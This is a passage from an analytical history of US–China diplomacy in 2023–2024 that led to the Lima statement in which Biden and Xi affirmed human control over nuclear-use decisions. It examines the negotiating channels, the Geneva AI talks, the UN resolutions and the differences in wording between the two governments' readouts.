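This separated the nuclear question from the new talks on AI, at least formally. It also bypassed the consultations between Mallory Stewart and Sun Xiaobo, where the Americans had struggled to get answers nine days earlier.

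The strategic channel had some advantages over both. A history of Biden's China policy from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which draws on interviews with 33 former officials, describes the channel as where the two governments negotiated what their presidents would announce. American officials told its researchers that power had become so concentrated under Xi that Chinese ministries struggled to get one another to act. Taking a request to the presidents could get results that the Foreign Ministry could not deliver. Only Xi could commit China on the use of nuclear weapons.

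The disadvantage was that nobody was obliged to make progress. A formal dialogue has an agenda, a delegation and usually a date for the next meeting, so outsiders can see when it stalls. Sullivan and Wang met privately every few months and had to make time for the nuclear question alongside Taiwan, Russia's war in Ukraine and technology controls.

### Too little dialogue

Lawfare gives several reasons why Washington did not get its pledge. One is that the two governments had hardly discussed military AI with each other, so even a non-binding statement on AI and nuclear weapons was an ambitious goal.

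This argument has some merit. Chinese officials had little experience discussing nuclear command and control with Americans, and an official who hears a new proposal on the subject from a rival will want to know what the wording covers and why the rival wants it.

But Sheehan told Semafor he had heard that the United States had approached China about military AI talks at different points and "had gotten burned", because its diplomats did not think the Chinese side was engaging seriously. If that is right, Beijing's reluctance partly explains the lack of talks, but the reluctance itself still needs explaining. The idea was also already familiar, since Sullivan had proposed it publicly in June.

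It is also unclear how much discussion such a short sentence needed. Defining "human control" would have required long talks, but the Lima version leaves the term undefined, and two governments that agreed on the basic idea could have written the sentence in an afternoon.

### A pledge already made

Another reason Lawfare gives is that the United States had already made the commitment it was offering. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a formal statement of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defence, repeated the promise in early November 2023. A joint pledge would therefore have required nothing new of Washington, while Beijing would have bound itself for the first time in exchange for an American restraint it already enjoyed.

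A related possibility is that Chinese officials favoured human control in principle but distrusted the proposal because it came from Washington. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of an offer because an adversary made it.

Lawfare presents both ideas only as possible factors, and other results from the same summit suggest that they should not be given too much weight. China evidently did not reject proposals simply because they came from an adversary. It agreed to restore military contacts, which Washington had requested in nearly every conversation with Beijing, and to act on fentanyl, which was at the top of the American agenda.

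The fentanyl agreement also shows that Washington could obtain a concession by offering something unrelated. In exchange for Chinese law enforcement against the chemical suppliers, the United States lifted its restrictions on the forensic institute that Sullivan and Wang had discussed in Malta. According to the Carnegie Endowment, American negotiators thought their counterparts needed to show their superiors that China "had received something in return". Biden's team first asked intelligence analysts whether delisting the institute would affect human rights abuses in China, and the analysts concluded that the effect was purely symbolic. Washington had no nuclear promise left to trade, but it had other things to offer. It is unclear whether American negotiators offered any of them in exchange for the nuclear sentence.

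### Other governments hesitated too

Other countries also had doubts. The first version of the American declaration on military AI, published in February 2023, included a commitment to human control over nuclear use, taken from the one the United States had made with Britain and France. By November the State Department had removed it. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, said at the United Nations on 13 November, two days before Woodside, that many governments had welcomed the commitment, but that the connection between AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion". She did not want it to become "a stumbling block" to endorsing the rest. Forty-five other countries had joined the declaration by then, but China was not among them.

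According to Lawfare, nobody outside the consultations knows which governments objected, or why. But Washington was consulting countries it hoped would sign, so presumably at least some of those that objected were on reasonable terms with it. That makes rivalry and distrust less convincing as a full explanation of China's position. The Americans were also in an awkward position, because they wanted Beijing to make roughly the same commitment they had just dropped from their own declaration to attract more signatures.

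### What had changed a year later

By the time the presidents met in Lima, the two governments were talking much more. Biden opened the meeting by saying that military leaders now spoke regularly and that experts from both countries had met to discuss AI risks and safety (White House, *Remarks by President Biden and President Xi Jinping*, 2024). The two governments' delegations had held one round of talks in Geneva, and Sullivan had seen Wang twice more.

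This is consistent with the argument that Woodside came too early, but more contact did not bring quick agreement. In June 2024, a month after Geneva, Tarun Chhabra said that China still did not accept the American policy restricting AI in nuclear use (The Washington Times, 2024). In July, China broke off the arms control consultations, and over that year the two countries talked less about nuclear weapons even as they talked more about AI.

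The American pledge had not changed, though Washington had repeated it. In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum that prohibited using AI to get around the existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. On this subject the United States had no more to trade at Lima than at Woodside, and the proposal still came from an adversary, but China accepted it. The existing American pledge may have made Beijing less interested in 2023, but it cannot have been a decisive obstacle unless Washington offered something else in return for the agreement in 2024 or Beijing came to see more value in the agreement.

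Lawfare had also warned that trust was so low and verification so hard that a shared view "may take a while". The two countries reached one a year later, although both problems remained.

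## The talks of January to October 2024

Sullivan and Wang Yi met again in Bangkok on the last weekend of January 2024 and talked for about twelve hours. Sullivan described the results a few days later in *The Future of U.S.-China Relations*, a public discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He said the main result was to "fix the launch of this AI dialogue", which would begin in the spring, and that he and Wang had discussed what it would contain. They had also agreed that Biden and Xi should speak by telephone soon.

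Sullivan did not mention nuclear weapons, but he may still have discussed them with Wang. He told the audience he wanted to respect the discretion of the channel, and Biden's aides had said after Woodside that Sullivan would keep raising the nuclear question there. He did say that he and Wang had compared where each country draws the line between economics and national security, and that their views had not fully converged, a disagreement that would return in Geneva. He also said Washington would keep updating its controls on advanced chips as the technology changed, so China had good reason to expect tighter controls when it entered the AI dialogue.

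Other officials from the two governments resumed discussions of nuclear weapons in January as part of the return to normal military contacts, according to Torode's Reuters report, *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI* (2024). The most likely occasion was the annual defence policy talks, which the Pentagon hosted on 9 January, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). In February China returned to its own proposal and urged the largest nuclear powers to start by negotiating a no-first-use treaty with one another.

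By March, China's public position on AI weapons was already close to what Washington wanted. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* cites a speech that month in which Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, said that nuclear weapons must never be used and that countries should "ensure that relevant weapon systems are under human control at all times." He did not connect the two points, but a government that believed both would have had trouble justifying opposition to human control of nuclear weapons. Rick Waters and Jeremy Chan, China analysts at the consultancy Eurasia Group, concluded that Beijing agreed with Washington on the principle and might say so after the AI dialogue. Chan added that other disputes might make Beijing reluctant to do so.

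Biden and Xi spoke by telephone on 2 April. The White House summary listed the AI talks among the Woodside commitments in progress. According to the Chinese summary, Xi warned that China would not sit back and watch if the United States insisted on containing its high-tech development. On 26 April Secretary of State Antony Blinken met Wang in Beijing, and they agreed to hold the first AI talks within weeks.

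### The request of 2 May

Six days later, Paul Dean, the second-ranking official in the State Department's arms control bureau, publicly asked China and Russia to match the promise that the United States, Britain and France had made in 2022. Reuters wrote in its headline that he urged the two countries to make the declaration, but his remarks seem less like a planned appeal in the transcript, the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024).

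Dean was briefing journalists in Asia online, mainly to promote the American declaration on military AI. Masakatsu Ota of Kyodo News asked him whether he saw any chance of controlling AI in nuclear command and control. Dean replied at length about the declaration, which 54 countries, but not China, had joined. He said the United States needed "a willing partner" on nuclear stability.

Dean made the request later in the briefing, when Colin Clark of Breaking Defense asked whether cyberattacks might move too fast for a human to approve each response. Dean was not sure that Clark had nuclear weapons in mind, but said the question reminded him of the American commitment that only a human being would decide to use them. He said, "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation." He thought such a statement would be especially welcome from all five permanent members of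 the Security Council.

Dean made this remark as an aside while answering a question about something else, and it repeated an idea that Sullivan had put to the same five powers eleven months earlier. But Dean's wording was narrower than the 2022 promise, which covered every action critical to informing a nuclear decision and carrying it out, and so could include the handling of warning data. Dean spoke only of the decision itself, as the Lima statement later would. There is no evidence that he meant to offer Beijing an easier version of the promise.

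A statement by all five powers would have needed Russia's agreement. Sullivan (2026) wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. In August 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that outside experts were still calling for a five-power statement, but warned that bringing AI into nuclear diplomacy had pitfalls. If Sullivan is right about Russia, a statement by Washington and Beijing alone was the more realistic goal.

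### The Geneva meeting

The governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May. In the days before, American officials lowered expectations by telling reporters that they were not seeking a joint statement or any other particular result, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024). The officials wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of AI. Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, reported that the delegations would also compare what they meant by "risk" and "safety".

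The officials ruled out discussing joint research in advance, and one said that American "technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". In Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, a senior official declined to say whether Washington would prioritize the nuclear issue. The official expected to discuss "the full range of risks" but would not prejudge any specifics.

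Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI at the Center for a New American Security, thought nuclear weapons were an obvious place to start. In *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024), he called strict human control over them "a low bar to clear for agreement on military AI".

The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team opposite Chhabra and Center.

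The White House summarized the talks in *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese Foreign Ministry posted its own summary on social media, and the newsletter Geopolitechs translated it.

| | US summary | Chinese summary |
|---|---|---|
| Its own delegation | White House, State Department, Commerce Department | Foreign Ministry; Ministry of Science and Technology; National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning body); Cyberspace Administration; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; the party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission office |
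| Subjects | Each side's approach to AI safety and managing risk | Risks of AI, global governance, AI for economic and social development |
| International rules | A global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A leading role for the United Nations |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |

Neither government listed its defence ministry as a participant, so the organisations that operate nuclear weapons apparently sent nobody. Wang Yi was represented by the party office he directs, which came last on the Chinese list.

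The complaints were the sharpest part of both texts, and the Associated Press' *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024) led with them. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), an English version on the Chinese government's website, uses the harsher word "repression" where the newsletter's translation has "pressure". According to the Chinese text, both governments agreed that AI carried risks as well as opportunities. The White House called the discussion candid and constructive.

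Four people who were there later gave the Los Angeles Times a gloomier account for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said the Americans had arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls.

The Foreign Ministry's summary supports part of this, since the ministry publicised its protest against American restrictions, but it does not show how much of the seven hours the protest took up. The newspaper does not give the nationality of all four sources, but they describe American disappointment, and a Chinese participant might describe the talks differently. From Beijing's point of view, the Americans had refused in advance to negotiate on the AI policy that China cared about most.

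Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attributes the failure to who attended. He writes that Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, give the same explanation. Yang's job fits this explanation, but China's list also includes its science ministry, its industry ministry and its main internet regulator, the agencies an American AI expert would want to meet. If there was a mismatch, it must have been in the individuals those agencies chose or in their instructions.

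Instructions seem the more important of the two. Singer writes that a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax its controls on AI chips and China would make stronger safety commitments, was also rejected in 2024. More engineers on the Chinese side would not have settled whether to make that trade. The American delegation also included the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls, so Chinese officials could complain to it directly.

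Sullivan agrees that Geneva produced no significant results, but he thinks the meeting was still an important step. He writes that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work, though he does not name these areas.

### Nuclear weapons at Geneva

MacCarthy and Schonander also write that the Geneva meeting "focused on AI military applications". Neither government's summary mentions military uses of AI, and nor does the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), which announced the meeting. When officials briefed the press, they compared the talks to civilian efforts such as Biden's executive order on AI and the declaration from Britain's AI safety summit, but did not mention their own declaration on military AI. An account from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a Beijing university, lists the same subjects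 as the Foreign Ministry. MacCarthy and Schonander give no source for their description, and it is probably wrong.

It is unclear whether nuclear weapons came up in the talks. The Japan Times reported that officials from both countries stressed a shared wish to prevent nightmares "like a computer-triggered nuclear war". Six months later, Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024) reported that the talks "are not believed to have touched on nuclear weapons decision-making".

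Both reports may be right, because the delegations could have agreed briefly that nobody wants a computer to start a nuclear war without discussing how either country makes that decision. The Japan Times story is the better evidence on whether anyone raised the subject, since it appeared within days of the meeting and has details, such as the coffee machine, that probably came from someone who was there. Neither report suggests that the delegations negotiated a text, and in June Chhabra, who had led the American team, was still saying that China did not accept the American policy.

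The separate arms control talks had stalled. On 15 May, the day after Geneva, Bonnie Jenkins of the State Department told a Senate committee that China had declined a second meeting after the one in November 2023. It had also given no substantive response to the three proposals the Americans made at that meeting, according to Liang and Kuramitsu. When Senator Chris Van Hollen asked about China's proposal on no first use, Jenkins said she knew of it, but that American agencies would have to consider it together. She also questioned how the policy fitted with China's buildup. When Lloyd Austin met China's defence minister in Singapore on 31 May, nuclear weapons were on the agenda, but neither side announced any progress.

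### Two resolutions at the United Nations

Diplomats in New York were having more success with civilian AI. The United States drafted the UN General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus on 21 March 2024. China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors. The resolution promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI to support sustainable development. It encourages governments to protect human rights and personal data, to have AI systems tested for risks before and after release, and to help poorer countries get access to AI. An American official told Breaking Defense that the United States had "negotiated very hard" with China over the text.

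The General Assembly adopted China's resolution on 1 July, also by consensus, with the United States among more than 140 co-sponsors. It concerns capacity-building, which means helping developing countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and research they need to use AI. It also calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, and China can quote this wording when it objects to American export controls. Ambassador Fu Cong, the former head of arms control, presented the resolution.

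Co-sponsorship was a small commitment for both governments, since General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. Each country got its main theme into a UN text, safety for the United States and development for China, and each accepted the other's. Both resolutions apply only to non-military AI, so they did not directly address human control of nuclear use. But they showed that officials from the two countries could agree on written language about AI while their governments were fighting over chips. In its readout of the Lima meeting, the White House cited the two co-sponsorships as part of the groundwork for the presidents' agreement on AI.

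### The suspension of July

On 17 July, sixteen days after the Assembly adopted China's resolution, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian announced that China had stopped discussing a new round of arms control consultations with the United States. He said Washington was entirely responsible because it had kept selling arms to Taiwan despite China's protests. A month earlier, the State Department had approved the sale of about $360 million worth of attack drones and related equipment to Taiwan.

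Matthew Miller, the State Department's spokesman, replied that China was following Russia's lead by refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes continued. His complaint was fair, but it applied equally to the previous two years of Chinese policy. Beijing also gave up little by cancelling talks that it had shown little interest in holding. Jenkins had testified in May that China would not schedule a second meeting. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Future of US Nuclear Arms Control Policy* (2024), a notice for a July event with Mallory Stewart, said that Moscow and Beijing had so far refused to engage substantively.

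China kept its other contacts with Washington in place, which it had not done after Pelosi's visit in 2022. The restored military contacts and the meetings between Sullivan and Wang continued. If the White House had left the question of AI and nuclear command to Stewart and her Chinese counterpart, the suspension would have ended that discussion too, at least officially.

### Sullivan in Beijing

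Sullivan flew to Beijing in late August for his first visit to China as national security adviser. He spent 14 hours in meetings over three days and saw Wang, Xi and General Zhang Youxia. The White House transcript of his closing press conference contains no reference to human control of nuclear weapons or to the arms control talks that China had suspended six weeks before. On AI, he said only that the two sides had discussed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks".

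Sullivan was specific about other results, saying that the American commander for the Indo-Pacific would hold a call with the head of China's Southern Theatre Command, whose area includes the South China Sea. For the rest of Biden's term, he hoped for more progress on fentanyl and deeper military contacts that he could hand to the next administration. A reporter from Phoenix TV pointed out that Biden had announced arms sales to Taiwan 15 times, compared with 11 under Trump, and asked what the United States would do to reduce tension. Sullivan answered that the American One China policy had not changed.

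No American official had met a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission in eight years. Among the Chinese officials Sullivan is known to have met, Zhang was the closest to China's nuclear forces after Xi. Sullivan said they had discussed critical issues, including Taiwan, the South China Sea and cyber issues. Neither government has said that he raised AI and nuclear weapons with Zhang.

Two of the next steps from Beijing did not happen. Sullivan and his hosts had begun to plan a call between the presidents "in the coming weeks", but Biden and Xi did not speak again until they met in Lima. The second round of AI talks never took place under Biden. In May 2026, the newsletter AI Safety in China still described Geneva as the last formal discussion of AI risks.

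### The Seoul document

Less than two weeks after Sullivan left Beijing, China declined to endorse the "Blueprint for Action", a non-binding international text that included a promise of human control over nuclear weapons. About 60 countries adopted it at the second REAIM summit, a conference on the responsible use of military AI that South Korea hosted on 9 and 10 September. Nearly 100 countries took part in the summit, including the United States and China.

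Press reports quote the nuclear passage as part of the agreement that the summit adopted. According to a story from the news agency AFP in Fortune (2024), the document called it essential to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment". GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* uses the same quotation and describes it as a pledge by the countries that adopted the blueprint. Both reports date from the day of adoption, when journalists often work from advance copies. They are good evidence that the passage was in the text considered in Seoul, but weaker evidence that it remained unchanged in the final version.

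Many people took China's absence from the list of countries endorsing the Seoul document as a refusal to keep AI away from nuclear launches. In Lima, a reporter reminded Sullivan of that absence and asked whether and how Beijing had changed its position. Sullivan replied that he could not speak to China's decision-making, according to the White House transcript. China may have changed its position, but the Seoul document differed from the Lima statement in ways that make the comparison uncertain.

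The blueprint dealt with military AI in general, so a government that disliked any other part would have stayed out, whatever it thought of the nuclear passage. China had endorsed the shorter and vaguer document from the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in 2023, so it did not object to the conference itself.

The nuclear passage was also much broader than the sentence China accepted in November. "All actions" concerning nuclear employment could include checking a radar warning or preparing a list of targets, while human control over "the decision" does not cover those earlier steps. China was building an early-warning system at the time and might well have wanted to keep its choices open. It could have rejected the Seoul wording and accepted the Lima wording without contradicting itself, though its officials have not given this as the reason for their vote.

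The wording in Seoul also closely matched what the United States, Britain and France had written in 2022. To endorse it, China would have had to join a large group in supporting a text that its rivals had largely drafted, with nothing visible in return, whereas the Lima agreement involved only China and the United States.

### The October memorandum

On 24 October Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, which set rules for the American military and intelligence agencies. A framework that the White House issued alongside it prohibits agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing or executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

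The wording comes almost directly from the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of 2022, but its place on a list of prohibited uses of AI that applied across the national security agencies was new. The prohibition covers actions that inform the president's decision as well as the decision itself, so an agency could not let software alone judge whether an attack was under way and report the answer as settled. The agency could still use AI to sort or check the warning data, as long as people remained part of the process.

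The memorandum placed no obligations on China, and a later president could revoke it. It appeared about three weeks before the Lima meeting. American negotiators could have cited a specific rule in it if Chinese officials doubted the American promise, but no published account shows that they did.

### When the governments settled the sentence

Sullivan wrote in 2026 that the statement took "more than a year of negotiation." It was announced in Lima in mid-November 2024, so the talks must have started before mid-November 2023. That fits reports that Washington wanted a nuclear pledge at Woodside, and it means the two sides were already discussing the idea when they failed to announce a pledge there.

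The end of the negotiation is harder to date. Chhabra's statement in June 2024 is the last clear sign of disagreement. Seoul is a less reliable sign because the text there was so different. Beijing could have accepted the sentence at any time in the five months between Chhabra's statement and 16 November.

The two governments almost certainly worked out the agreement before the Lima meeting. Matching sentences in two languages need preparation, and Sullivan did not dispute that the two sides had negotiated in advance. GZERO Media, however, wrote that the two leaders "hashed out the agreement" in their 90 minutes together.

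A breakthrough was most plausible at the August meetings in Beijing. They were the last known talks between Sullivan and Wang before Lima, and Sullivan also met Xi, who could approve the sentence immediately. Sullivan's silence afterwards does not count against this, since both governments liked to save such results for their presidents to announce. But the governments could just as well have finished the agreement in October or November, through their embassies or in calls between officials, perhaps after Trump's election on 5 November.

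AI Safety in China credits the Geneva meeting with producing the nuclear agreement later that year. Given Sullivan's own assessment of the meeting, that is too generous, although the meeting may have helped officials understand what the other side meant by AI risk. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that there was less to negotiate than Sullivan implies. In their view, each country already wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons, and the two sides bargained only over the timing and setting of the announcement. Zhang Jun's speech in March is consistent with that view, but Chhabra's account of China's position in June conflicts with it. Neither government has published a draft of the sentence or said who proposed the final wording.

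## What each government published at Lima and how it presented it

On 13 November, three days before the presidents met, American officials gave no sign that a sentence on nuclear weapons was coming. During the White House's *Background Press Call on the President’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), a reporter asked which one or two agreements Biden most wanted to bring home. A senior official replied that there was not "a long list of outcomes or deliverables", the same phrase officials had used before Woodside. The official expected the presidents to review the past year's progress, and called the talks on AI "difficult but productive".

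The official did mention one nuclear precaution, saying that in 2024 both countries had for the first time given notice before launching intercontinental missiles. Earlier accounts had focused on China's notice in September, but the United States had evidently given notice of its own launches too.

Neither president mentioned nuclear weapons while the cameras were in the room. In *Remarks in a Meeting With President Xi Jinping of China*, Biden (2024) mentioned the experts' talks on AI, and Xi complained about American technology controls. If officials had already agreed on the sentence by then, they kept it quiet, and they had good reason to after the false report of a pledge the year before.

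### Four texts from one night

Biden began his opening remarks at 4:06 p.m. in Lima, which was 5:06 the next morning in Beijing. The English version of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout is stamped 08:28 on 17 November, or about 7:30 p.m. in Lima if the stamp gives Beijing time. A short item from the state news agency Xinhua, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), is stamped 09:55. *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a longer commentary from the ministry's spokesperson, is stamped 12:04. These stamps record the latest update, so the pages may have gone up somewhat earlier. The White House readout has the date but no time.

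| | White House readout | Chinese ministry's readout | Ministry spokesperson's overview | Xinhua's short item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb before the nuclear clause | "affirmed" | "stressed" | "affirmed" | "stressed" |
| AI named in the nuclear clause | No | No | No | Yes, "instead of AI" |
| Risks and safety of AI | Included | Left out | Included | Left out |
| Prudent development of military AI | Included | Left out | Included | Left out |
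| International cooperation and AI "for good" | Included | Included | Included | Included, and in the headline |
| Place of the nuclear clause | Fifth of eight paragraphs | Third paragraph from the end | Last paragraph of the "common understandings" | Second of two sentences |

The White House and the ministry worded the nuclear clause almost identically, using the same thirteen English words from "the need" onward in all three of their documents. Their wording differs more elsewhere. Both governments listed the same seven principles for managing the relationship, but the ministry called them "guiding principles" and put mutual respect first and managing competition last. The White House put managing competition first, did not call the items guiding principles, and described mutual respect as something that all countries should show one another.

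In the rest of the passage on AI, the White House and the ministry's spokesperson covered the same points in the same order, but in slightly different English. The White House wrote that the presidents wanted to "address" the risks of AI and "consider carefully" those of military AI, while the spokesperson used "deal with" and "seriously consider". Such small differences would be likely if each government had translated or lightly edited an agreed passage. Officials probably agreed on the substance of the whole passage and took more care over the exact English of the nuclear clause.

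The ministry's first version uses a different verb from the White House readout, which suggests that its translators did not copy the identical clause after the White House published it. A translator who was copying would probably have taken the verb as well.

### "Affirmed" and "stressed"

A suspicious reader might conclude that Beijing chose "stressed" rather than "affirmed" to avoid appearing to have made a new commitment or moved toward Washington. Affirming something means taking a position on it, while a speaker can stress a point that everyone accepted long ago.

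The Chinese-language readout rules this out. Han Mo and Yang Yijun reported it from Lima for Xinhua, and the local newspaper Nanhai Today printed the same wording on 18 November as *习近平同美国总统拜登在利马举行会晤* (2024) ("Xi Jinping meets US President Biden in Lima"). Everything about AI and nuclear weapons is in one long sentence, which begins with the presidents' view that the two sides had held a candid and constructive dialogue on AI governance. The sentence then turns to the UN resolutions, uses the verb 确认 ("affirmed") to introduce the need for international cooperation, and ends with the clause on nuclear weapons.

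The usual Chinese word for "stressed" is 强调, which the Chinese text uses repeatedly for Xi's own remarks but not in this sentence. The nuclear clause depends on "affirmed", or possibly on 认为 ("believed"), the verb that opens the sentence. The ministry's translators split the sentence into four in English, so they needed a new verb for the last one and apparently supplied "stressed" themselves.

Chinese translators also rendered other parts of the readout differently. In the Chinese text, Biden assures Xi that the United States does not seek to oppose China by strengthening its alliances. The foreign ministry's English version has him saying that American alliances "are not targeted against China". *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), a longer news report from Lima that China's Ministry of Commerce reposted, has him saying that Washington does not seek "to revitalize" its alliances against China.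 These differences don't imply that the two ministries disagreed. The foreign ministry also switched to "affirmed" in its second English text, about three and a half hours after the first, so the choice of verb is not evidence of how firmly China was committed.

The nuclear clause in the Chinese text, 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, can be read in two ways. The natural reading in context matches the official English, which says that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the grammar also allows the reading that the two countries should uphold a decision to have humans control the use of nuclear weapons.

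The second reading would be somewhat broader, because the use of a weapon includes what happens after a leader has decided. The writers probably did not mean this, since the two countries had announced no earlier decision to uphold and the ministry translated the clause the other way twice in one morning. But neither government signed a text that would settle which language prevails if the two differ. A treaty normally has a clause stating that both language versions are equally authentic or that one of them prevails.

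"Maintain", on the other hand, has the same meaning in both languages (维持 in Chinese). By speaking of maintaining human control rather than establishing or restoring it, the presidents implied that people already make the decision in both countries. That made the sentence easy for both to accept, since neither had to admit to a problem or announce a change. Each government was also vouching for its own existing arrangements, which it keeps secret.

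### What China's first readout left out

The ministry's first readout left out the need to address the risks of AI, the need to make AI safer, and the point about developing military AI prudently. It kept international cooperation, AI for good, and the nuclear clause. The Chinese-language version has the same omissions, so translation did not cause them.

The omissions fit a pattern. After Woodside, Beijing had also announced the AI talks without mentioning risk or safety, while Washington said their purpose was to address both. Chinese officials generally preferred to present AI to the public as a field for development and cooperation. Lack of space is a poor explanation for the omissions, since the ministry had room for seven lessons that Xi drew from the past four years, four red lines, and China's positions on issues from Taiwan to the Korean Peninsula.

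But the ministry kept the nuclear clause while cutting the words around it. If the commitment had embarrassed Chinese officials, it would have been the obvious thing to cut, leaving only the White House text to state it. They apparently thought the clause had to appear. They may also have had an understanding with the Americans that it would, although no published account describes one.

The spokesperson's overview restored all the missing words. Its stated purpose was to "share a bit more on the context" of the meeting. It omitted the readout's long paragraph of Biden's assurances about Taiwan, alliances and a new Cold War, and added more praise for Xi's approach, including an extended comparison of the relationship to a mansion whose dome, foundation and pillars Xi had supplied at successive meetings.

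Nobody involved has said why the ministry restored the words. The Americans might have complained that China had shortened an agreed passage, or the ministry might equally have planned to issue a ceremonial account first and a fuller statement of results later. Either way, the restoration greatly limits what anyone can infer from the first readout, because China publicly accepted the language on AI risk and military AI the same day, in a text on the ministry's website.

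The two texts may not have reached the same readers, however. Nanhai Today still printed the readout, which did not mention AI risk or military AI, the day after the overview appeared. Anyone who relied on that newspaper would have learned that the presidents wanted humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not that they saw any danger in AI. This is only one local paper, but the readout was the standard text for Chinese news organisations to carry.

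### Where AI comes in

Neither the White House nor the Chinese foreign ministry mentions AI in the nuclear clause itself, so readers have to infer the connection from the surrounding text. In the American readout, the sentence before the clause is about the risks of AI and the one after it is about military AI. In the spokesperson's overview, the nuclear clause and the military AI clause form a single sentence. In the Chinese-language readout, the nuclear clause completes a sentence about AI governance.

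The ministry's first readout in English has the weakest connection between nuclear weapons and AI. The sentence on nuclear weapons ends the paragraph, after one about international cooperation and AI for good. Someone who read only that last sentence might not realise it had anything to do with AI.

Xinhua removed the doubt by writing that the presidents wanted humans, "instead of AI", to control the decision. This was clearly the intended meaning, and Sullivan described the statement in much the same way. The added words were probably an editor's clarification rather than a distinct Chinese position, since they do not appear in the longer news report on the Commerce Ministry's site, which closely follows the foreign ministry's text.

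The official clause doesn't mention AI, which makes it slightly broader than Xinhua's version. For example, a government could build a system that launched missiles whenever enough ground sensors detected nuclear explosions and headquarters stopped answering. Such a system could follow a fixed rule, without AI in the modern sense. It would still conflict with the official clause, because no person would have made the decision to launch. Under Xinhua's wording, a lawyer could argue that the presidents had only been talking about AI.

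The negotiators are unlikely to have had this in mind. More probably, they put the clause in a passage on AI and thought the meaning was obvious. The vaguer wording may also have helped Beijing politically, because officials could present the clause as part of China's long-standing views on nuclear weapons as easily as part of a bargain on AI. This is only a possibility, since no Chinese official is on record as explaining it that way in the weeks after Lima.

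### What Sullivan told reporters

In Lima, Sullivan described the sentence as the main result on AI. In his opening remarks to the press, transcribed by the White House, he called it "an important step forward" on AI safety and risk and said it would appear in the readout. He also said it was a first for the two countries together. Nothing in the public record contradicts that, but the commitment was new only for China, since Washington had made it in 2022. NPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) also reported that China had never made the statement before.

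Sullivan also called the sentence an "agreement", and told reporters that it would be described that way in the readout. In the readout, the White House wrote that the leaders "affirmed" a need, and did not use the word "agreement". Sullivan's description was still accurate, since two presidents who affirm the same thing have agreed on it. But the difference matters when working out what either government has to do. The sentence sets no deadline and requires no further meeting or reporting.

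When a reporter asked Sullivan to put "a little more meat on the bone", he said that two countries trying to reduce nuclear risk "need to start somewhere". He argued that they should agree on basic principles and build on them, and that human control was a good place to begin because it was a straightforward proposition. He thought it gave the two governments a foundation for working together on both nuclear risk and AI safety.

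Officials who have accepted a principle can go on to discuss what it requires, such as whether a leader should ever act on a warning that no person has checked. If the United States and China had failed to agree even on human control of nuclear use, it would have been hard to expect anything more demanding from them. But agreement on the easiest point is weak evidence that they will agree on harder ones. By Sullivan's own account the danger was not imminent, so neither side had to give up anything it was known to be planning.

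The comparison with missile notices fits his argument poorly, because both countries had given them that year without first agreeing on a general principle. The two militaries' crisis communications working group had also met in late October, and officers who run ships and aircraft had met in early November, according to the background call. The two countries therefore already had a basis for reducing risk in some areas, but it did not extend to nuclear command or AI.

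Sullivan described Lima as "the start of something that we hope can be carried forward." He suggested that responsible nuclear powers were obliged to work toward further steps, but said he was not projecting any and that it was up to Beijing whether to work toward them.

Two reporters pressed him on whether China had changed its position. He referred the one who brought up the Seoul document to the Chinese government. He answered the other only by contrasting Lima with Woodside, where there had been no agreement, and added, "I'll leave it to you to fill in the gaps."

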